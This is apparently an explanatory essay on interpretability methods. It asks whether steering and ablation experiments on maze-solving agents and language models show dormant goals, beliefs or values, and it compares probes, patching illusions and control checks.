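### When an addition test misses a usable signal

Stan also illustrates how an addition test can fail because the experimenter chose the wrong direction. Earlier attempts to edit such models using linear probes did not change the path. Spies and colleagues attribute this failure to Stan's two-feature code, in which one feature was specific to the connection and the other appeared at semicolons in general. A probe finds a single direction, which can be a mixture of the two.

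Suppose the probe's direction combines 0.6 of the general feature with 0.8 of the specific one. Moving 5 units along it raises the specific feature by 4, as intended, but also raises the general feature by 3. The later layers then receive a distorted representation of the semicolon along with the new connection. If the path doesn't change, the experimenter may conclude that the model doesn't use the connection's representation, although raising the specific feature alone might have worked. Terry's code had only one feature for each connection, so this problem should be much smaller there.

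A language model can also recover from steering partway through its answer, so a score for the final part of the answer can miss a change that steering caused at the beginning. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that Llama-3.3-70B corrected itself in this way in 3.8% of trials, compared with under 1% for smaller models.

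## When steering works by a route the network does not normally use

An addition test can also change the behaviour as intended by acting through a part of the network that normally plays no role in that behaviour. The result is a false positive if the experimenter concludes that this part of the network ordinarily helps select the goal.

### An agent that collects keys in order

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studied an agent trained on Heist, another Procgen game. A Heist level has up to three locks, and the agent must collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open them and reach a gem. The network resembles the mouse's but is smaller, with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15.

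The author tested whether the agent would keep to this order when it didn't have to, using a maze with four arms, no locks, and a key or the gem in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first in 93% of runs. The author then added the same number to every activation in one layer, trying a range of numbers.

| Layer | Number added | First target |
|---|---|---|
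| Late (conv4a) | None | Blue key in 93% of runs |
| Late (conv4a) | +4.8 | Green key in 94% |
| Late (conv4a) | −5.8 | Red key in 52% |
| Early (conv2a) | +0.30 | Red key in 75% |

At the extremes, the agent more often collected nothing, but otherwise it still found its way through the maze, so the edit redirected the agent without destroying its ability to navigate. This redirection is surprising because a uniform offset contains no information about the green key's location or appearance, so the network must have found the key from the image.

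It is also hard to predict which values will work, as the author acknowledges. Raising the activations in one layer led to the green key, and raising them in another led to the red key. The figures above are the best results from a search over many offsets.

### What the offset might imitate

The author noticed that the average activation of some channels jumped whenever the agent collected an object. In one episode, the average for channel 18 of the late layer rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 at the end. Activations were strongly negative in the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit, and returned to near zero around each object once the agent had collected it. The author proposes that negative activations mark places still to visit.

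If so, adding 4.8 everywhere makes the activations look like those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. This fits the switch to green but not the switch to red, because subtracting 5.8 should imitate an earlier stage, when the agent still pursues the blue key. The author is unsure why this happens.

The switch to green may use the network's ordinary mechanism while the switch to red uses some other route, which is one reason the two offsets might differ. In channel 18, adding 4.8 to the average of −12.6 gives −7.8, which is within the range of that episode, while subtracting 5.8 gives −18.4, well below it. This is only a guess from one channel in one episode, and even the positive offset differs from collecting a key, which changes the activations mainly around that key. The author warns that an offset can reliably redirect the agent through a mechanism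 the network does not normally use.

A second experiment gives better evidence for the proposed mechanism. The author set the activations in three of the four arms to zero, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. When the author shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever they contained. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect, and leaving out one of the 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

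Zero is a normal value for these activations, so this result is less likely to come from an abnormal state. The combination may still be unusual, because activations near zero normally occur after the agent has collected the object, while here the object is still visible. The experiment is also a removal test, although it redirects the agent. It suggests that the agent needs the negative marks to enter an arm, but not that adding marks to an empty arm would attract it.

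The author also tried to attract the agent by setting a channel to a chosen value at a single location. Many of these edits worked, but most of the successful ones needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. In the published illustration, a high value attracted the agent, although the proposed mechanism uses negative values to mark places to visit. Some channels may use the opposite sign. Even so, these edits are weak evidence about what guides the agent in ordinary play. The same doubt applies to the +5.5 edit that Mini and colleagues made to channel 55, because real cheese produces a far lower value.

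### How a patch can activate an unused pathway

An edit of normal size can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, examined patches that replace only the part of the activations lying along one direction. If v is a direction of length 1, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations in two runs, patching from A into B gives

$$\tilde h_B=h_B+\bigl(v^{\top}h_A-v^{\top}h_B\bigr)\,v$$

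Suppose a layer of the mouse's network has two activations. The first is 4 when there is cheese and 0 when there isn't, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0, but if it rose above 1, later layers would make the mouse take a certain turning. The computation that normally leads the mouse to cheese bypasses this layer.

Suppose run A is a maze with cheese, with activations (4, 0), and run B is the same maze without cheese, with activations (0, 0). The direction v = (0.71, 0.71) is halfway between the two axes. A's position along v is 4 × 0.71 = 2.83, and B's is 0, so the patch adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) = (2, 2).

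| Part of run B replaced with run A | Activations | Mouse takes the turning? |
|---|---|---|
| First activation | (4, 0) | No |
| Second activation | (0, 0) | No |
| Both activations | (4, 0) | No |
| Only the part along v | (2, 2) | Yes |

The runs differ only in the first activation. The patch transfers half of that difference to the second activation, which never varies by itself but produces the entire effect. The experimenter could easily conclude, wrongly, that v represents the cheese and guides the mouse. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

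The cheese vector avoids this problem because it is the whole difference between two real runs. In the example, that difference is (4, 0), which has no component along the second axis. The risk is greatest when a researcher finds a direction by searching for whatever changes the output.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. To name the right person, the model relies on a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. They looked for this signal with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended.

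They searched in two places. One was inside a layer that earlier research had found to contribute little to the task. The other was the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Inside the layer, 3,072 activations feed into only 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. Makelov and colleagues split each direction into an ineffective part and an effective part, then patched along the effective part alone. (For the residual stream, "effective" means readable by the three attention heads mainly responsible for supplying the name.)

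| Patch | Cut in the right name's lead: inside the layer | Cut in the right name's lead: residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Effective part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |

A cut of more than 100% means that the wrong name scored higher than the right one on average. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as expected for a direction the model uses. Inside the layer, most of the effect disappeared without the ineffective part. Replacing all the layer's activations with those from the other sentence slightly increased the right name's lead.

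The search also found a direction with a stronger effect after the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random numbers. A layer with random weights has learned nothing about names, so a successful search is poor evidence that a layer has learned the signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the original layer could instead contain two real signals whose effects normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely, partly because exact cancellation would have to occur in many layers.

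### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They argue mainly that the splitting test can reject a direction that is plainly genuine.

They use a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as

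$$y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x$$

The input affects the output only through the third activation. The first activation varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second stays constant, although changing it would change the output. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the third activation changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along an equal mixture of the first two gives activations of (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

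Wu and colleagues split the genuine direction, (0, 0, 1), into an ineffective part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and an effective part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the effective part raises the output to 1.8, so only 20% of the original effect remains. The genuine direction therefore looks illusory by the splitting test.

However, this result depends on leaving the effective part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the direction this part spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but the arithmetic shows that it would shrink. The rescaled patch gives activations of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so none of the effect is lost.

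| Direction | Output after the full patch | Effective part, original length | Effective part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine (third activation) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Illusory (mixture of first two) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

This corrects the example, but the test still fails to single out the genuine direction. Without rescaling, the genuine direction loses more of its effect than the illusory one, and with rescaling, both pass. The toy network has only one output, so the rescaled effective part is the same for both directions. GPT-2's layer has 768 outputs, so the test has a better chance of distinguishing directions there, but Wu and colleagues are right that it shouldn't decide the question alone.

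They also argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a mixture of effective and ineffective parts is a fact about the network's geometry. This is true, but it doesn't show that the network uses the mixture. The strongest evidence against the direction in GPT-2 is that replacing the whole layer's activations with those from the other sentence did not move the answer towards the wrong name. That test doesn't require splitting the direction into parts.

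Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the experiments are partly convincing. The patch inside the layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the measure can show a 50% cut when the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is a fair warning, but GPT-2 normally gives the right name odds of about 33 to 1. A 46.7% cut on this measure leaves odds of between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one layer.

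A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues is easier to criticise because they trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may just supply one memorised answer. The tests in the name task, by contrast, used new names and sentence templates.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2, they changed 70% of answers by patching the residual stream and about 4% by patching inside the layer. Both groups' results suggest that the layer contributes little to the signal. They disagree mainly about whether the partial success inside the layer would mislead anyone.

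### An unused pathway is not a dormant goal

Makelov and colleagues call a direction dormant if its ordinary values make almost no difference to the output but some other value would. A dormant goal requires much more than this, because a direction can meet their definition without carrying any information about a goal. In the two-activation example, only the first activation carries information about the cheese, and only the second can move the mouse. Only the experimenter's patch connects them, so the layer contains no dormant cheese goal.

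Almost any network has some activation that would change its behaviour if it were large enough. A goal representation is therefore dormant only if the activity carrying the goal's location can itself drive behaviour, at a strength the network could reach on some real input. A pathway that is inactive in every maze tested may be active in others. Finding a maze where it guides the mouse to the cheese would be good evidence that the network sometimes uses it, but the experimenter would still need the combined tests to tell whether it is dormant or redundant in the original mazes.

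An edit that works by an abnormal route can still be sufficient to control behaviour. Liu and Chen (2026) note in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that such an edit may be acceptable if the claim is only about control. But the offset's success doesn't establish that the Heist agent has a separate representation of the green key as a goal.

### Checking the size of the edit

The simplest check is to compare the edited activations with normal ones. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example of a steering vector that sometimes activates a hidden pathway. Their small network has four activations and chooses class A whenever the sum of three later units is positive. Inputs from class B give activations of (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), and the average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).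 Adding this difference changes the choice to A in both cases:

| Original activations | After adding the difference | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | A unit silent on every normal input |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | A unit that some class A inputs also activate |

The hidden unit computes

$$\max(0,\;h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

which is 0 for every normal input but 0.5 in the first case. A check on each activation would catch this, because the fourth is normally 0 or 1 and never negative. The same vector can therefore work by a normal route on one input and a hidden one on another.

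An edit can stay close to normal activations and still work by a route the network does not normally use. Liu and Chen planted extra pathways in four language models and ensured that they were inactive on all the test prompts. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which successful edits depended on them. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", distance from normal activations identified these edits worse than guessing, with average scores from 0.21 to 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The edits that used a planted pathway tended to lie closer to normal activations than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small edits change the model's choice, while genuine successes often needed larger ones.

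A check on later layers worked better. It held each later neuron within its range from normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal, the score dropped to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models.

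In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended heavily on out-of-range activity. This suggests that such false positives are rare for these tasks, but the check for out-of-range activity almost always misses abnormal combinations. When Liu and Chen searched Qwen2.5-7B with the most obvious directions excluded, the check flagged about 30% of the successes in one task. They call these candidate false positives because the true mechanism there is unknown.

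### Comparing with random directions and splitting the edit

Steering with a random direction of equal size tests whether any large disturbance would have the same effect. For the Heist agent, an experimenter could add 4.8 to a random half of the activations and subtract it from the rest. Every activation would then move as far as before, but the shift would no longer be uniform. If the agent still switched to the green key, the result would not support the idea that the offset imitates a later stage of the game. The author found many other kinds of steering far less effective, which is some evidence that the uniform shift matters.

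Comparing a direction found by a search with a random direction is too easy a test, because the search has already rejected many directions that don't work. A better control is to repeat the search where there is no learned representation to find, as Makelov and colleagues did by randomising a layer's weights. Joshi and colleagues similarly warn that good scores on interpretability measures in general may not distinguish a real structure from a random one.

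Splitting an edit can show whether the part that carries information about the goal is also the part that affects behaviour. In a convolutional network, the experimenter can split it by place as well as by direction. If negative activations mark places to visit, raising them only around the blue key should send the Heist agent to the green key, since collecting the blue key changes the activations in roughly the same way. If raising them everywhere except around the blue key works just as well, the offset probably redirects the agent by some other route.

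## Goal, or belief about where the goal object is

Even when an edit works through the network's normal mechanism, it may change how the network represents the world without changing its goal. Raising an activation in channel 55 can send the mouse to an empty square. The network's goal may now be to reach that square, or it may still be to reach the cheese, which the network now represents as being there. The mouse takes the same path either way, so the addition test succeeds in both cases.

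Philosophers treat this as a difference between two attitudes to the same content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) contrasts believing that a house is on fire with intending to bring that about, and calls the question of how AI systems might realise such distinctions important but under-investigated. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that probes suit belief-like attitudes but don't obviously extend to goals without independent information about what the goals are. The maze image shows where the cheese is, so an experimenter can train a probe for its location. No image shows what the network is after. ("Belief" here means only a record of how things are that can guide behaviour.)

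### The dispute over channel 55

A commenter on the team's forum post about the maze experiments asked why the team called channel 55 part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". The commenter thought it at least as likely that the channel simply encodes a belief about where the cheese is, since the agent's model of that location ought to change when the cheese moves, and the activations in channel 55 do change.

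Turner replies that any motivation must eventually reduce to parts that are not themselves motivational, so channel 55 can be part of one even if it looks like a mere record of location. Turner also defines "cheese-seeking motivation" as the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a target that tracks the cheese when cheese is present. Channel 55 belongs to that computation, so on this definition changing the perceived location is part of retargeting the motivation.

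The premise about reduction is right, but it doesn't settle what a given part does. A thermostat consists of a thermometer and a dial, neither of which has a goal on its own. Warming the thermometer and turning down the dial both switch the heating off, but only turning the dial changes the temperature that the thermostat maintains. The definition avoids this difficulty by covering both parts. It would also cover the early layers that first detect the cheese, so a part of the motivation in this sense can still be a belief about where the cheese is.

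Peli Grietzer gave a more specific reason for the team's wording, which was that different cheese-tracking channels seem to start different computations, each encouraging the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. The team found that editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 had an effect only in certain parts of the maze. This suggests that the later layers don't use the channels interchangeably. But the channels could all still be records of the cheese's location, even if the later layers use them differently.

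The commenter accepted that motivation reduces to simpler parts and that editing a belief can redirect the mouse, but did not expect such edits to give scalable control of a capable planner. The commenter argued that states of a planner's world model do not map reliably to broad kinds of behaviour, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket. Turner agreed, and added that the main attraction of the research was understanding how learned motivations are structured, not practical control.

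The commenter's argument seems sound. If an experimenter makes a delivery robot register a parcel in the kitchen, the robot will go there only if it still has to collect the parcel, has no more urgent task and doesn't check the kitchen first. The mouse has no memory, and the experimenter repeats the edit at every step, so the network cannot correct the false location. Even so, the team informally estimated that in the largest mazes, editing the eleven channels would bring the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14%. The edit changes the cheese's apparent location but not how strongly the corner attracts the mouse.

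### When subtracting cheese looks like hiding it

The cheese vector fits the belief reading better than the motivation reading. Subtracting it often made the mouse act as though there were no cheese, and the vector worked in other mazes only when the cheese was in nearly the same place. Grietzer suggested that the vector changes the network's ability to see cheese at that place. Subtracting it would then amount to "nothing to see here", while adding it would amount to "there is definitely cheese here", which should change little if the network can already see the cheese.

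In some mazes, subtracting the vector didn't have the same effect as removing the cheese. This is only weak evidence against Grietzer's suggestion, because the vector is inexact once the mouse has left its starting square.

Another commenter proposed subtracting a cheese vector at successive layers to find where the network shifts from processing the image to planning. Subtracting the vector from the pixels would erase the cheese from the picture. If subtraction also works at later layers, the network is presumably still decoding the image there, and planning would begin at the layer where subtraction stops working. The test is useful, but failure at a layer would show only that the cheese's contribution there depends on where the mouse is. That happens when a network plans a route, but also when a single filter covers both the mouse and the cheese.

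### Why removal and addition can't separate the readings

Let $b_i$ be the strength of the network's record that there is cheese at square i, u the weight that later layers give to cheese, and k the pull of the corner. Suppose the mouse goes to square i whenever

$$u\,b_i>k$$

With k = 2, the tests come out as follows:

| Edit | Value u | Record at the real cheese | Record at an empty square | Mouse goes to |
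|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 0 | The cheese |
| Erase the record | 3 | 0 | 0 | The corner |
| Move the record | 3 | 0 | 1 | The empty square |
| Lower the value | 1 | 1 | 0 | The corner |

Removal and addition both succeed on the record, although only u makes cheese worth pursuing. Weakening the record to a third of its strength would also have the same effect as lowering the value to 1, because only their product matters. A smaller activation in a cheese-tracking channel could therefore reflect either a weaker belief about where the cheese is or a lower value placed on it. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs an edit that changes only one factor, or a second behaviour that depends on only one.

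### Changing value and leaving location alone

Researchers who study animals can change how much an animal wants an outcome without changing what it knows about how to get it. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* gives two criteria for goal-directed behaviour. The behaviour must reflect knowledge of what an action leads to, and the animal must want that outcome when it chooses. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes the standard experiment, in which rats learn to press one lever for food pellets and another for a sugar solution. The experimenters let the rats eat their fill of one of the two, then offer both levers but deliver no reward. The rats press more for the food they haven't just had, although they have had no chance to learn anything new about the levers.

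Value can also go up. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes experiments in which rats first tasted a sour or bitter liquid mixed with salt. When the rats were later short of sodium, they sought out the sour or bitter taste by itself, even if they had not yet tasted salt while short of sodium. The two experiments are in effect a removal test and an addition test on value.

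The maze network doesn't become sated, and the reward for cheese was 10 throughout its training. It therefore had to compute the cheese's location in each maze, but never needed an activation to represent how much cheese is worth. An experimenter could train a new agent in mazes whose border colour shows whether cheese earns a reward or a penalty, then move the peak in its cheese-tracking channels. If the channels represent location, the mouse should move towards the peak's new position under one colour and away from it under the other. If they represent the attraction itself, the mouse should move towards the new position under both colours.

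An object that the network represents but doesn't seek would provide another test. Walls are one candidate, since the network has to represent them to find its way. The n = 1 network offers a closer comparison, because it never goes out of its way for cheese even though the cheese is visible in the image. If its middle layers tracked the cheese's location, and changing the location they represented did not change where the mouse went, then representing the cheese's location would not be enough to make a network pursue it.

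### Value edits in language models

Recent experiments on language models come closer to changing value alone. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, call a representation evaluative if it reflects how favourable something is to the model in its current context (ice cream is good), and descriptive if it reflects some other property (ice cream is cold). They had Gemma-3-27B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, computed a score for each task from the choices, and trained a probe to predict the scores. They then added the probe's direction to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from those for the other. Going from strong steering against a task to strong steering in its favour raised the model's chance of choosing it from about 1% to 99%. Random directions had no effect.

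The text of the two tasks stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the edit changed value. But such edits don't always work. *The Value Axis* (2026) trained 50 models to prefer a particular word. The share of trials in which the preferred word scored highest on an internal measure of value rose from 21% to 36.2%. Yet steering an option's value in the user's part of the text didn't make the model choose it more often. The two experiments used directions built in different ways, which may explain the conflicting results.

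Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tried to rule out any effect of visible words. They had a model write short passages about two meaningless "zones" without steering. They then added a vector for positive or negative feeling while the model reprocessed the passages about one zone, switched it off, and asked which zone the model would continue in. The steering therefore changed only the results that the model stores for earlier words. Positive steering made the zone more attractive and negative steering made it less so, and the effects were robust in five of seven models. Most models could still repeat a passage word for word, so the edit had left their factual memory largely intact.

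The belief reading also fits this case. Steering on passages about visits by a person called Maya moved the model's own choice about as much as steering on passages about its own visits, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested. The steering also shifted predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone, at least as much as it shifted the model's own choice. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the steering mostly changes how good the zone seems, whoever is choosing. The model may therefore have acquired something like a belief that the zone is good, because an edit to its own goal should have changed its own choice more than its predictions about other people.

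### Comparing a probe with the raw observation

A probe provides evidence of a goal only if it finds something that isn't already obvious from the input. One check is to train a second probe on the raw observation instead of the network's activations. If it does equally well, the first probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network computed anything.

The probes that Oozeer and colleagues used to detect cheese at a fixed position would probably fail this check. The cheese always occupied the same pixels, so a linear probe on the image should detect it almost perfectly.

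Bush and colleagues compared the probes behind their Sokoban steering experiments with baseline probes on the observation. The probes on the agent's activations did far better. This alone doesn't prove that the agent was planning, because the baseline used only a square or its immediate neighbours to predict what the agent would do there, whereas the agent's activations at that square could combine information from the whole board. It is more convincing that the probes' predictions improved when Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, although the board had not changed. The steering experiments then showed that the agent acted on the information the probes had decoded.

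For language models, Gilg and colleagues compared a probe on Gemma's activations with a baseline probe on a separate model that encodes the content of a text. Under Gemma's usual persona, both probes scored benign tasks above harmful ones, by 4.52 points for the Gemma probe and 3.23 for the baseline. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the Gemma probe scored harmful tasks higher by 1.15 points, while the baseline still scored benign ones higher by 1.01. The baseline was a strong one, since it did reverse under some other prompts, such as an instruction to lie. The difference under the evil persona suggests that Gemma's activations reflected a changed preference and not just the content of the conversation.

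### An agent whose goals could not be steered

*Searching for Goals* (2025) got the opposite result in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The author trained a transformer with about 5 million weights for a billion steps, then linear probes on its activations to predict which goal the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the best next task clear. Steering with the probes' directions did not make the agent pursue other goals.

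The evidence supports a weaker claim than the author's conclusion that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. When the observation already contains the answer, equal scores can't show whether the agent also computed it. The steering failure is stronger evidence, but a probe's direction can miss a signal that the network uses, as happened with Stan's two-feature code for maze connections. The agent might also represent its goals non-linearly.

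The author then looked for goals in the weights, the fixed numbers that training sets and that stay the same from one input to the next:

1. Copy the trained agent and train the copy for another 50 million steps on a different reward, such as one for killing cows and nothing else, while penalising changes to the weights.
2. Rank the weights by how much they changed.
3. Graft only the most-changed weights onto the original agent.
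4. Measure the reward that the agent earns under the new scheme over 1,000 episodes.

Grafting 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to do as well as the retrained copy. In the published examples, grafted agents made torches, built bridges across water or killed cows.

### Goals held in weights

Grafting is an addition test on weights. It shows that a small set of changes is sufficient to redirect the agent, but not that the original agent kept its goals in those weights. The fifty million steps of extra training could have built a new preference or strengthened an old one. The number of changed weights is also small partly because a penalty discouraged the training from changing more than necessary.

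The author suggests that the grafted weights may strengthen reflexes triggered by certain situations, such as approaching a nearby cow, and finds no sign of long-term planning towards a goal. There also seems to be no single slot into which an experimenter could write any goal. Each set of weights is tied to something specific, and most of the new rewards were for things the original training had already rewarded. A matching removal test would reset the weights tied to cow-hunting to their values from early in training, then check whether the agent stops hunting cows but still makes torches.

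If an agent's preferences are encoded in its weights, the usual tests on activations can miss them. There may be no activation that represents "cows are worth hunting", only a tendency to respond to cows when they appear. Steering can still trigger this tendency by making the network register a cow, but that would again change the agent's belief.

Grafting could also provide the missing value edit for the mouse. An experimenter could retrain a copy of the mouse's network with a penalty for reaching the cheese, then graft only the weights after the eighth layer into the original. The cheese-tracking channels depend only on earlier weights, so their activations for every image would stay the same. If the mouse stopped going to the cheese, and moving the peak in channel 55 no longer attracted it, the attraction must depend on what later layers do with the location.

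### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for beliefs and plans in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received grids from 7×7 to 15×15 as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its position and the goal. It chose one move at a time.

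To recover the model's representation of the grid, Arghal and colleagues took activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began its written reasoning. A probe used these activations and a square's coordinates to predict what was in that square. A small neural network probe was about 70% accurate, and 75.7% at best. A linear probe reached only 39.1%, so the information appears to be encoded non-linearly. The probe labelled between 83% and 99% of true goal squares as goals, but it also gave that label to many nearby squares. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was correct in 80% of the smallest grids and 20% of the largest, though on average it was less than two steps from the true goal.

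Here too the input contains the answer, because each square is a separate symbol in the prompt and looking it up would give the right label every time. The probe shows that the model's activations at the end of the prompt contain an approximate map, but not that the model used this map to choose a move.

Arghal and colleagues therefore compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map, and found that 82.5% were optimal on average. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, which they interpret as sensible action on imperfect beliefs. That is possible, but the real grid predicted the moves better, with about 87% optimal. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61% to 87% were right on the real grid, depending on grid size. Many of the map's errors may therefore come from the probe rather than the model. A useful control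 would shift the goal by the same distance in a random direction and count how many mistakes that explains.

They had more success decoding plans, where the labels were the model's own future moves. A decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the written reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% by guessing. Over the same period, the probe's accuracy on the map fell from 75% to 60%.

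In the full paper, Arghal and colleagues also intervened on activations. They paired 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did change it when done at the grid text or at the position just before the answer. In a control where the move should have stayed the same, it did in all 144 cases.

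Neither result shows whether the model uses the decoded map. Copying every layer at the grid's text is close to changing the text itself, and copying every layer just before the answer may transfer a decision already made. The failures at single layers don't show that the map is unused, because other layers and positions may carry the same information. The model's written reasoning may also have already named the move, and later layers could then get it from that text. Arghal and colleagues leave the causal link as an open problem.

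The study also shows why an experimenter has to check that the model isn't seeking the object used as a control. Arghal and colleagues included a key that opened nothing in some grids. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. An arbitrary symbol without such associations would be a better control. The experimenter could then instruct the model to reach that symbol instead of the goal. This would change the value of the locations but not the locations themselves, so any activations that carried the value should also change.

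## How to judge whether a goal representation is dormant

A goal representation is dormant if it could drive an agent's behaviour but doesn't do so in the situations that experimenters have tested. To call a representation dormant, they need to show three things:

1. A probe reads the goal better from the activations than from the raw input.
2. Removing the representation together with its backups changes nothing in a stated set of contexts, not even the probabilities of actions the agent rarely takes.
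3. Raising the representation to a strength that it reaches on some real input makes the agent pursue the goal competently, by sensible routes and from different starting points.

The first condition excludes information that merely passes through the network. The second excludes representations that already influence behaviour, including those whose effect is redundant or outweighed. The third excludes inert representations, and edits that work only at strengths the network never reaches on its own.

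The third condition implies that a dormant representation must be weaker in the contexts tested than on some other input. If the channels that track cheese already respond to it as strongly as they ever do, and the mouse still walks past, then raising them further would exceed their natural strength, so the representation isn't dormant. It may be inert, or another signal may be outweighing or blocking it.

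| State | Removal with all backups | Raising to natural strength | Removal of the competing goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Behaviour changes | Works where the signal and its backups were off | Agent still pursues the goal |
| Outweighed | Probabilities shift, often without changing the chosen action | May or may not be enough | Agent pursues the goal |
| Gated | No change while the gate is shut | No change while the gate is shut | Agent pursues the goal only if the competitor kept the gate shut |
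| Inert | No change | No change | Agent doesn't seek the goal |
| Dormant | No change | Agent pursues the goal | Agent doesn't seek the goal |

A gated representation needs a second signal before it can affect behaviour, like the goal signal in the toy AND circuit, whereas a dormant one only needs to become stronger.

Neuroscientists have found something close to a dormant representation in mice. In *Memory retrieval by activating engram cells in mouse models of early Alzheimer’s*, Roy, Arons and colleagues (2016) gave foot shocks in a box to mice with a genetic condition resembling early Alzheimer's disease. A day later, these mice showed much less fear of the box than healthy mice did. The researchers had used a light-sensitive protein to label neurons that were active during the training. When they shone blue light on these cells in a different box, the mice froze as much as healthy ones,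 but the original box still did not bring back the memory the next day. *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia* (2017) uses the term "silent engrams" for memories that light recalls and natural cues do not. Roy and colleagues then strengthened the incoming connections of the labelled cells, which restored natural recall, and killing the cells afterwards reduced it. They didn't kill the cells while the memory was silent, when there was little recall to lose. Light is also a less natural test, and *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* cautions that it changes the excitability of nearby neurons too.

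### Four possible results of the two tests

Removal and addition can each succeed or fail, and every combination of results has more than one explanation. Choosing between the remaining explanations takes a further experiment for which they predict different outcomes. Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one, which you can do with a magnet but not by looking at the filings or weighing them.

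| Removal | Addition | Possible explanations | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes behaviour | Works | The representation is in use, or the removal did damage and the addition took an abnormal route | Make a random removal of the same size, and repeat the addition at natural strength |
| Changes behaviour | Fails | The representation needs another signal, is already at full strength, or differs from the experimenter's imitation of it | Start where the signal is absent, and copy in activations from a real run that shows the behaviour |
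| No change | Works | The representation is dormant, redundant or outweighed, or one of the edits missed it | Remove all carriers together, measure probabilities, and then remove the competing goal |
| No change | Fails | The representation is inert, gated or heavily outweighed, or both edits missed it | Repeat both edits where the agent is known to use the representation, then try more contexts |

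The eleven cheese-tracking channels in the n = 5 network belong in the top row. Replacing their activations changed the mouse's choices, and raising those activations at an empty square drew the mouse there. The cheese representation in that network is therefore not dormant in general, although it may have no influence in some mazes.

The cheese vector gave the second result, perhaps because the cheese signal was already at full strength.

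The hardest result to interpret is when neither ablation nor steering changes behavior, because an edit to the wrong place also changes nothing. An experimenter needs a positive control, a case where the edit should work. If the same procedure redirects a network that pursues cheese, its failure in another network is much stronger evidence that the representation there is inert or gated.

### Why the expected result doesn't prove dormancy

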